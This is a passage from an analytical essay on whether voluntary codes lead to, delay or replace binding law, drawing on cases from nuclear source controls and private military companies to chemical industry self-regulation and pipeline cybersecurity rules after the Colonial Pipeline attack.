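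The pressures Guzman and Meyer describe are weak here partly because outsiders see little of how states implement the code. During the drafting, some experts wanted the agency to provide information on how far importing states had implemented it, if those states consented. According to a Stimson Center policy brief, the IAEA's data on national legal frameworks is not public. States meet every three years to compare experience, and experts from 103 countries attended in 2019. At the end of that meeting, Juan Carlos Lentijo, the IAEA official in charge of safety and security, credited the code with "stronger regulatory control of radioactive sources" but said the independence of regulators needed improvement. Because his agency sponsors the code, his criticism is probably more reliable than his praise.

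### The American statute

The United States went furthest in turning the code into national law. A statute of 8 August 2005, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Radiation Source Protection*, cites the code by name and date and adopts its definitions of Category 1 and 2 sources. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear materials, 180 days to ban exports of these sources that it had not specifically approved. The Commission may approve an export only if the buyer can lawfully hold the source, the receiving country can manage it safely, and the two countries have exchanged notifications before shipment.

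Congress also ordered a mandatory tracking system within a year. Each source must have a serial number or other unique identifier. A holder must report any change of possession within 7 days and any loss of control within 24 hours. Breaking the rules on exports, imports and transfers can bring a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000. The penalty clause does not mention the tracking rules, so the Commission has to use its other powers to punish breaches of them.

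This took 23 months from the code's approval, compared with 44 years for the IAEA's advice on guarding nuclear material inside a country. Little of the code was lost, and some duties became stricter. Under the code, an exporter need only satisfy itself "insofar as practicable" that the importing country is capable, but the statute has no such qualification. The code's national register has no set reporting deadlines, whereas American licensees have a deadline measured in hours. The main omission is Category 3, which the statute covers only if the Commission decides to add it.

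This case supports the narrower claim that an international text can remain voluntary and still supply the content of binding rules inside a country that wants them. It is not simply a case of conduct changing without law, because the code's recommendations are largely about what national legislation should contain, so a government that follows them has to make law. The statute also puts some pressure on other countries. A country that wants to buy a powerful American source must be able to manage it safely, much as buyers of Australian uranium must apply INFCIRC/225. But that pressure comes from American law and the size of the American market, with the code as the standard.

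### Private military companies

Governments that hire armed contractors have a similar problem supervising them, often in countries where courts barely function. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on this in 2006, and 17 states finished the Montreux Document in September 2008. Its first part restates the existing legal duties of states. The second lists 73 good practices for states that hire such companies, states where they operate and states where they are based, such as checking a company's record before granting a licence. Nearly 60 states have since declared support, as have the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

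Switzerland later passed its own statute, which took effect in September 2015. It bans companies based in the country from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad and requires them to notify the authorities before providing security services there. The companies must also join the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, a voluntary 2010 code for companies that grew out of the Montreux process.

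This is limited evidence of influence, because Switzerland had sponsored the Montreux Document and was the state most likely to follow it. Switzerland also had a more immediate reason to act, since the holding company of Aegis, a large British security contractor, had moved to Basel in 2010 and caused a political row. The US Defense Department provides better evidence. It is one of the world's largest customers for these services, and it came to require its security contractors to meet a management standard based partly on the document.

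Customers without that wish could ignore it. Russia never declared support for it, and the Wagner Group, a Russian company with close ties to the state, went on to fight in Ukraine, Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali. Many of the states that signed were already trying to control their contractors, or were at least embarrassed by them.

Efforts to write something stronger have moved slowly. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in 2010 to consider a binding convention. In 2017 it created another to prepare an international framework, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. By 2025, 17 years after Montreux, those talks had produced drafts but no agreement.

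### Norms for state conduct in cyberspace

The UN's norms for cyberspace are the most widely endorsed of these texts. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power supplies. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that called on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

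On the same day, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included this attack, a second one on the Ukrainian grid a year later, and NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage to companies worldwide. Russia denies involvement.

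UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus in March 2021, but attacks continued. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the Viasat satellite network disabled modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. In 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. China rejects the accusation. Gaining such access may not violate the norm, which concerns damage and disruption. In July 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to continue the discussion.

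The norms may have had an effect that the record doesn't show. Attacks that governments decide against leave no trace, and every UN member endorsed the norms, so there are no outsiders to compare with. Governments do cite the norms when they accuse each other, which bases the accusations on standards both sides have accepted. But an offender's reputation suffers only if others can identify it, and nearly five years passed between the first Ukrainian blackout and the criminal charges.

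A treaty might not have restrained Russia's hackers any better than the voluntary cyber norms did. The UN Charter has prohibited the use of force against other states since 1945 and is as binding as any international law, yet Russia invaded Ukraine. The norms' voluntary status is therefore at most part of the reason the hackers ignored them.

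## The case that voluntary codes delay or replace law

A voluntary code can improve conduct a little and still leave the public worse off if it leads people to stop asking for a law that would have improved conduct more. Critics often say that such codes have this effect, and they usually offer a code's weakness as evidence. But a code displaces a law only if it lowered demand for the law and the law had a real chance of passing.

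### Why an industry might do just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that getting a law passed takes effort and money. People who live near factories have to find out what the factories emit, organise, and pay for lawyers and lobbyists. They will do this only if they expect the law to be worth more than the campaign costs. An industry can therefore cut its pollution until the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies a campaign. This resembles the way firms keep rivals out of a market, which economists had long studied, except that it works by making opponents better off rather than by the typical method of making entry less profitable.

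Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would force an industry to cut its toxic emissions by 60 tonnes. Residents value each tonne cut at $1 million, and each costs the industry $500,000. A campaign costs $20 million and always succeeds.

| | No voluntary cut | Voluntary cut of 20 tonnes | Voluntary cut of 40 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What residents would still gain from a law | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
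| Do they pay $20 million for a campaign? | Yes | Yes | No, they would only break even |
| Final cut in emissions | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| Cost of the cuts to the industry | $30 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Residents' benefit, less any campaign costs | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

A voluntary cut of 20 tonnes does not help the industry, because the law passes anyway. A cut of 40 tonnes saves the industry $10 million and leaves residents no worse off, since they avoid paying for a campaign. Maxwell and his co-authors find that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off once the cost of the political fight is counted. Replacing a law with a voluntary code is therefore not always bad, even though emissions in the example end up 20 tonnes higher than under the law.

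The result is less comforting when opponents find it hard to organise. If the campaign cost $50 million, a voluntary cut of 10 tonnes would be enough to prevent it. The result also depends on residents knowing what the industry has done. If companies promise 40 tonnes and cut only 10, and nobody can check, residents don't campaign and gain $10 million, when a $20 million campaign would have left them with $40 million.

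Maxwell and colleagues also studied American data on toxic releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more where the threat was greater. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies act to avoid a law, but it does not show that their action prevented one. The finding is equally consistent with the view that codes work without law, because that view also relies on the threat of regulation. The two views differ on what would have happened if the industry had done nothing.

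Some voluntary pollution cuts may have little to do with politics. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon considers the possibility that pollution is a sign of wasteful production, in which case a company would save money by reducing it and would do so without any threat.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the economists Egorov and Harstad model a contest over time between companies, activists who can organise boycotts, and a regulator. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. For a slow-moving harm, a few years' delay might be acceptable in return for a cheaper solution, but it is much harder to justify if a disaster could happen in the meantime.

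### Testing the effect on voters, activists and officials

The argument depends on people wanting a law less once an industry has acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might demand environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped recruit the activists. The experiments measured how presenting participants with companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected their support for government regulation.

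Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter regulation. Including activists and officials makes the result more convincing, because these groups include the people who start campaigns and draft laws, while most voters never lobby for a pollution rule. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A code that a trade association imposes on all its members should therefore reduce the demand for law more than one company's promise, although companies outside the association would weaken the effect.

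Answers in an experiment are only indirect evidence of how a legislature would vote. Participants react to a short description, while real campaigners can watch a programme for years and publicise its failures. In two other American studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices sometimes had the opposite effect, increasing public support for making those practices compulsory, though the result varied with people's political orientation. One possible reason is that a company's action draws attention to the problem and shows that a remedy is affordable. Malhotra and his co-authors have shown that displacement can happen, but their experiments cannot show how often it has stopped a real law.

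### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems a likely case of a voluntary code displacing law. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched Responsible Care the following year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989. By 2000 the industry had versions in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

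The chemical industry had an obvious motive to regulate itself. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes emerged in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The trade magazine Chemical Processing acknowledges the argument that Responsible Care began as a defensive move to "head off an avalanche of regulation", though it considers the programme's later development remarkable.

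If Responsible Care was meant to prevent legislation, it largely failed. In 1986, Congress had already required plants to report their toxic releases to the public. In November 1990, thirteen months after the American chemical industry adopted the code, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered regulators to write rules on preventing chemical accidents. The code may still have made the amendments milder than they would otherwise have been.

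The programme placed many requirements on companies on paper but few in practice. Every member of the association had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year and sent in a form signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

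### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the reports that the 1986 law required to compare members with other companies. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year.

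Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not. After 1990 the members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The difference was small, about a tenth of the typical variation between firms, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. That stricter test is not very informative, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

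The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. At the firm level, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards non-members. They also describe how membership could act as a "smoke screen", since a common code makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. After an accident, a careless member could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A code could therefore reduce the pressure on individual companies without affecting legislation.

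Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, or that they had already made the cheapest improvements. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to account more directly for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Using data from 1988 to 2001 on more than 3,000 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. But in a companion study of accidents over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

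Both findings could be right. An explosion injures the company's own workers, destroys its equipment and appears on the news, so managers have strong reasons to use whatever they learn from other members about preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and reducing them often costs money. If this explanation is correct, Responsible Care helped companies share useful knowledge but failed where they had to act against their own interests. Both estimates rely on statistical corrections for which companies joined, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size.

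### What outside checks changed

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified the programme's collective action problem. Every chemical company gains when the industry's reputation improves, even if it contributed nothing. He recommended that government and outside groups take part alongside the industry.

The American association moved in this direction after its members were criticised for their pollution. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox worked, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and pointed to a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members later had to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems too. According to a federal report cited in King's article for the Tuck School of Business,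 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

Certification made it harder for a company to sign the form and do nothing, but it set no limit on emissions. Auditors certify how a company manages its environmental work, so a plant with an excellent management system can still release more than its neighbours. The pollution estimates above use data that end in 1996 and 2001, before certification, so they are not evidence about the current programme.

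King concludes that effective self-regulation needs impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the body that American nuclear operators set up to inspect each other's plants. That body had the backing of a federal regulator, and its findings once led to a plant's closure.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) provide broader evidence for this point, which is probably the best reply to the displacement argument. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants that had promised to find and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding suggests that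 some managers acted partly from conviction. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep the promise.

Short and Toffel therefore see self-regulation as a useful addition to enforcement that cannot replace it. But if a government cuts inspections because a code looks promising, it removes one of the conditions that made companies keep their commitments.

### Chemical site security before the law

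The attacks of September 11, 2001 raised fears that terrorists would release toxic gas near a city or steal ingredients for a bomb. In June 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the security code its representative mentioned to the Duke newspaper. Members had to assess their sites, improve security and have outsiders verify the work. The code was stricter than those King and Lenox had studied, but it applied only to members.

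Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a chemical security bill in autumn 2001, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The chemical industry then lobbied against it, several senators on the committee withdrew their support, and the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not authorise federal security rules until October 2006.

This gap of about four years is the closest American chemical regulation has come to a voluntary code displacing law. A bill with unanimous committee support failed just after the industry had adopted a code it could offer as an alternative. But companies also objected strongly to the bill itself, which would have pushed them to consider switching to less dangerous chemicals and processes, and they would probably have fought it with or without a code. It is impossible to measure how much the code contributed to the bill's failure, and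 it may only have given senators a respectable reason to do what lobbyists were asking.

The code later gave companies a reason to support legislation. Members were paying for guards and fences while competitors outside the association could avoid the expense, and by 2005 the association was asking Congress for national rules. A code that is expensive to follow can therefore increase the demand for law, contrary to the displacement view.

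### The federal programme

The Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. Companies had to report their holdings of more than 300 listed chemicals above set quantities, and officials used the reports to decide which sites were high-risk. By 2023 they had classified about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a company to correct its failings.

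The programme kept some of the flexibility of a voluntary code. Companies chose how to meet the standards, and officials could accept an industry's existing security programme in place of a plan written for the government. Inspectors still found alarm systems that nobody monitored and employees without complete background checks.

Congress had to keep renewing the legal authority for CFATS. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 for a two-year extension. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023), and the authority expired on 28 July. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites, require reports or make companies follow their own plans. It could only encourage them to maintain their security measures, as it did in its *CFATS Announcement*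 (2023).

Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* describes companies' concern about the lapse of CFATS. It also reports that about 100 inspectors moved to ChemLock, a separate voluntary programme that offers free advice, training and site assessments. Industry groups have kept pressing for CFATS to return, and Representative Laurel Lee of Florida tried to revive it through an annual defence bill, according to 3E, a company that sells chemical compliance services.

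### What happened when the duties became voluntary again

CFATS had still not been renewed in September 2026, more than three years after it lapsed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Chemical Security* (2026) that each high-risk site now decides for itself what security it needs.

The lapse could have been an unusually good test of what a law adds to voluntary practice, because the same sites had a legal duty and then lost it, but nobody collected the results. GAO found that CISA had never assessed the effects, no longer received inspection data, and had not kept its old records in a form that auditors could use. GAO spoke to six companies and three trade associations, too few to show whether thousands of other sites kept their guards and alarms. Many probably did, since they had already bought the equipment and the American Chemistry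 Council still requires its members to follow its own security code. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice cuts in running costs such as guards.

Companies did lose one safeguard they could not replace. Under CFATS, the government checked people with access to dangerous areas against its terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot see. It was checking about 500,000 people when the programme ended, and over the years had identified 13 who were on the list. The checks cost about $500,000 a year. A match does not prove that someone planned an attack, but both the companies and CISA told the auditors that losing these checks was the most serious consequence of the lapse.

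The voluntary substitute, ChemLock, has also shrunk. CISA had 214 active chemical security staff at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 52 a year later, and it has stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. In its proposed 2026 budget, the administration linked a cut of $40 million and 178 posts partly to the end of CFATS (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). A voluntary programme evidently also needs money and staff, and may be easier to cut because no law depends on it.

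GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their workers checked voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal and resource problems and saying that its existing help, including ChemLock, met the recommendation's intent. Officials were using one voluntary programme as a reason not to create another, which resembles displacement. But voluntary measures did not cause the original lapse. Companies, the agency and nearly the whole House wanted to keep the law, but its temporary authority expired and one senator could block a quick vote.

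### How much of this is delay?

Most of the evidence from the chemical industry concerns weak codes. Responsible Care did little or nothing to reduce members' pollution in its first decade, but Congress passed major legislation in that decade. The security code coincided with a delay in legislation of about four years, but the industry's lobbying explains the delay at least as well. The failure of American bills on genetic engineering is also hard to attribute to a code, because bills often fail where no code exists.

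The experiments on voters, activists and officials provide better evidence that voluntary programmes lower the demand for law. Codes have therefore probably delayed or softened some laws, particularly where support for the law was already marginal and a whole industry had signed up. A code alone is much less likely to hold back a law with strong public support after a disaster.

A weak code is most likely to displace law when outsiders believe it is strong. A law required all large plants, members or not, to publish their emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care was not reducing its members' pollution. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The same is now true of chemical security, because neither Congress nor the public can see whether high-risk sites have kept the protections they were once required to maintain.

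## The case that disasters, not codes, produce binding rules

In 1986, less than two years after Bhopal, Congress required American chemical plants to report their toxic releases publicly. The American industry adopted its code only afterwards, so the code did not shape the law. Sequences like this support the fourth view, that governments legislate after serious harm and a code matters only as a text they can draw on when they do.

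The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that specialists keep proposals ready for years and wait for an event that makes politicians want one. The event makes a proposal easier to pass but no better. If that is right, years of experience with a code, which are central to the first-draft view, have little effect on when a binding rule arrives.

Accidents are so common that almost any law comes after one, so the sequence alone is weak evidence that disasters produce binding rules. A fairer test is whether much the same proposal failed before a disaster and passed after it. Rules on reporting nuclear accidents nearly meet that test.

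### Two nuclear accidents and one proposal

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radioactivity escaped, and no other country had to protect its people. Two years later the United States proposed an international agreement on responding to nuclear accidents. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* reports that American diplomats pressed for the treaty until 1984 without success. Many governments thought the treaty would intrude on matters they regulated themselves, and some were content with voluntary guidelines.

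In January 1984 the IAEA published guidelines on how countries should help each other after an accident, and in January 1985 it published guidelines on when they should warn each other of a release. The agency had already circulated model assistance agreements in 1967, before Three Mile Island, according to Watanabe. The new guidelines offered wording that neighbouring countries could adopt in their own agreements. By April 1987 no country had negotiated such an assistance agreement through the agency.

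On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA for two days, by which time radiation had spread over much of Europe. The Soviet Union had sent experts or observers to the meeting that produced the 1985 guidelines, though an IAEA official told GAO that the Soviets had not participated actively.

The IAEA's board called for two treaties on 21 May 1986 and, according to GAO, wanted both to incorporate the guidelines. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and finished on 15 August. Governments adopted both texts on 26 September, five months to the day after the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October, and the convention on assistance on 26 February 1987. It helped that each needed the consent of only three states to take effect, a number that Argentina's expert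 found worryingly small.

The 1985 guidelines were still recent, and the main change since then was the Chernobyl accident. This is good evidence that Chernobyl determined the timing of the treaty. But Three Mile Island was also a famous accident, and it led only to guidelines. Chernobyl's fallout, by contrast, landed on many of the countries whose agreement a treaty needed.

### What the treaties took from the guidelines

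The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended that a state report any actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The Notification Convention uses almost the same phrase in defining the accidents a state must report. The table compares other provisions of the conventions with those guidelines and the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984).

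| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger linked to the plant's emergency plan | Warn a neighbour at once if the plan alerts outside authorities and the emergency zone crosses the border | None |
| Contents of a warning | The facility, the time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures | Nearly the same list, as far as the state has the information |
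| Joint planning and exercises | Recommended | No duty; states may consider separate agreements |
| Control of foreign helpers | The host country directs the work; the helpers' leader keeps immediate control of the team | The same |
| Duty to help | None | None, but a state must promptly say whether it can |

Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had left out much of the 1985 text, particularly its advice on joint planning. Iran's expert had proposed mentioning advance planning in the treaty but withdrew the wording after the American expert opposed it. The record of the final session, in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), contains many similar complaints from governments that still accepted the result.

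The most serious complaint was about the duty to notify. Neither text defines "radiological safety significance", so the country that has the accident decides whether its neighbours need to know. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state should also have to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures for its own population, but the meeting did not accept this. Italy reserved its position on the treaty's scope, and Luxembourg's expert called the threshold too imprecise. France and Italy later warned that a government could delay just as the Soviet Union had done.

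The US State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data, and that a fixed definition could discourage prompt reporting. The objection is reasonable against a numerical threshold but weak against the proposal from Austria, Italy and Switzerland, because a government knows without calculation whether it is evacuating a town.

The trigger that the treaty omitted would not have covered Chernobyl anyway, because emergency zones usually extend tens of kilometres at most and the plant was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. But the treaty's vague wording mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so even a government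 that admitted the release could have argued that the treaty did not require a warning.

The experts spent much of the meeting on accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines did not mention. Most of them wanted the treaty to cover all accidents, but the United States would not accept a duty to report those involving weapons. They reached agreement only on the last day, with an article saying that states "may notify" others of accidents the treaty does not otherwise cover. The five recognised nuclear powers then promised to do so voluntarily. The drafters therefore moved fastest where the guidelines already had an answer, although the threshold was a partial exception.

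### The reactor rules that Chernobyl did not bring

Notification treaties apply only once something has gone wrong. Austria, Finland and West Germany also proposed compulsory reactor safety standards, with international inspections, after Chernobyl. The IAEA's existing codes and guides on reactor safety could have supplied the content of those standards, but in a 1983 survey only nine of the responding countries had officially endorsed them or used them as regulatory requirements.

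In November 1986 more than 170 experts from 48 countries concluded that compulsory international rules on reactor safety were unnecessary. The United States argued that an agreement would settle on the "lowest common denominator", and many governments regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility. Instead, they expanded a voluntary programme in which foreign experts visit a plant by invitation and give its government confidential advice. The IAEA increased the programme's funding to cover 9 visits in 1987 and 17 in 1988. Even the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety left the codes voluntary.

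So the same disaster, in the same year and at the same agency, turned one set of voluntary texts into law and left another voluntary, probably because they placed different burdens on governments. A promise to report accidents requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens, and every government wants its neighbours to make the promise. Compulsory reactor standards would have immediately brought inspectors and expense to the 26 countries that operated nuclear plants, and these countries had the most influence over the decision.

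### Voluntary security for American pipelines

The United States has nearly 3 million miles of pipeline carrying gas, oil and other hazardous liquids. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, in 2001 and gave it authority over pipeline security. A 2007 law required the agency to issue pipeline regulations if it thought them appropriate. TSA relied on voluntary measures for almost two decades (Parfomak and Jaikaran 2021, *Pipeline Cybersecurity*). Its staff visited company headquarters for interviews of seven or eight hours, and later inspected individual sites if the company agreed. The agency published formal guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018.

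GAO audited the programme in 2018 and 2019 and made 15 recommendations. Leslie Gordon, a GAO official, summarised the findings for the Senate in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021). TSA chose the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems by how much fuel they carried, but it let the companies decide which of their facilities were critical. Gordon reports that the companies operating at least 34 of the 100 systems said they had no critical facilities. Since the site inspections were mainly for critical facilities, a company could largely avoid them by naming none. Some of the companies may have answered honestly, because TSA had not defined the key terms in its criteria.

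GAO also found that TSA had not checked for over five years whether companies acted on the advice from its headquarters reviews. TSA's method of ranking pipelines by risk left out cyber threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA also did not track how many companies followed the guidelines. It therefore could not have shown whether the voluntary approach was working.

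In a campaign that began in 2011, hackers targeted 23 gas pipeline operators. The US government later said the hackers worked for the Chinese state. In February 2020 CISA described an attack that had reached control equipment at a gas compression facility and closed a pipeline for two days. Neither warning led TSA to make its advice compulsory.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline discovered that criminals had infected its business computers with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline. As a precaution, the company shut down its whole system, about 5,500 miles of pipe supplying the East Coast, and petrol stations across the southeastern United States ran short of fuel.

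The 2020 attack had gone further technically, because it affected control equipment, but drivers noticed the Colonial attack. This fits the disaster view well, though it also suggests that binding rules are triggered by public disruption, which is an unreliable guide to how dangerous an incident was.

TSA issued its first compulsory pipeline security requirements on 27 May, 20 days after Colonial discovered the attack. Companies with critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents within 12 hours. They also had 30 days to identify any gaps between their practices and TSA's voluntary guidelines and say when they would close them. TSA could act this quickly because a law lets it issue emergency directives without public consultation. It had held that power for years, and the attack made the agency willing to use it.

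The guidelines helped too, since TSA could cite an existing list of measures. But the directive only required companies to compare their practices with the list and report the result. The guidelines lacked several known protections against ransomware, although TSA had revised them again in April 2021, a month before the attack. TSA drew the stricter duties in its second directive, issued in July, from much newer security alerts by CISA and other agencies. These duties included specific protective measures, a recovery plan and an annual review of the design of each company's computer systems.

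TSA said that every company covered by the first directive had filed its assessment on time, but filing an assessment doesn't show that a company closed the gaps it found. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA needed to do better at tracking how companies carried out the 2021 directives and at following up. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies' assessments are confidential and TSA issued the second directive without making its measures public.

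### Five years without a permanent rule

Each directive lasts a year unless the government renews it. Companies complained that the early requirements ignored differences between pipelines, and a revised version gave them more freedom in how to meet the goals, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. TSA and a government oversight board have since kept extending the directives. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) describes a January notice that still requires critical pipeline companies to submit security plans to TSA for approval.

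A permanent rule has taken much longer. TSA proposed one in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. It would cover 115 pipeline systems, along with railways, public transport agencies and bus companies, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline companies would have to assess their security every year against goals based on a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards laboratory. The rule was still not final in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow it.

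Pipeline companies therefore have binding duties, but an agency must renew them each year. Renewal does not require a vote in Congress, so the duties are less fragile than the chemical security programme that lapsed in 2023. A future administration could still end them by letting them expire.

A wider law has also stalled. In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write a rule requiring companies in all critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover 316,000 organisations. It missed its October 2025 deadline, and Poireault (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine in September that the rule should move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain. In both cases the first legal step came fairly quickly, but the detailed rule did not. Public attention fades after a disaster, but the companies that will bear the cost of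 a rule stay interested in it.

### Rules without disasters, and disasters without rules

Disasters are not necessary for binding rules, since several of the rules described earlier arose without one. The code for ships carrying used nuclear fuel became compulsory without a major accident to such a ship. No dirty bomb had gone off when Congress cited the IAEA's code on radioactive sources in 2005, although the attacks of September 11 had made one easier to imagine. The treaty on chemical exports addressed a long-running problem rather than a single disaster. Britain made part of its code for connected devices compulsory without a disaster on the scale of Colonial.

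In most of these cases, governments had other reasons to agree. The ship code fitted into an existing treaty, and importing countries wanted control over the chemicals they received. A disaster matters more where the companies or governments that would bear the cost of a rule can block it, or where an agency has the power to act but prefers not to, as TSA did. The 2003 blackout in North America similarly helped make voluntary electricity standards binding.

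The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule fits the disaster view poorly. The Coast Guard had given ports and ships voluntary cybersecurity advice, and its binding rule took effect in July 2025. American shipping got a permanent rule before pipelines did, even though it had suffered no attack that disrupted the public as much as the Colonial attack. The Colonial attack did push several agencies to regulate, so the Coast Guard's rule was not wholly independent of it. But a 2002 law already required these ports and ships to have security plans, and the Coast Guard could add cybersecurity to that system, while TSA had to build most of its permanent programme from scratch.

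Attacks on American water systems in 2026 are a current test of whether disasters produce binding rules. In late August, Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* counted incidents in at least seven states and described two rival bills in Congress. One would give the Environmental Protection Agency direct authority over water companies' cybersecurity, and the other would have the industry's own standards body write the rules, as in electricity. *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House presented a partnership with Texas as its national model in September.

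*Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October the attacks had reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices lacked basic protections, so legislators could decide what to require without new research. A few months is too short to conclude that no law will follow, since Congress took longer than that after Bhopal. If the bills fail, the most likely reasons are disagreement over who should regulate and the lack of a disruption that most voters felt, neither of which better voluntary guidance would fix.

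## Why some codes stay voluntary: genetic engineering and DNA synthesis

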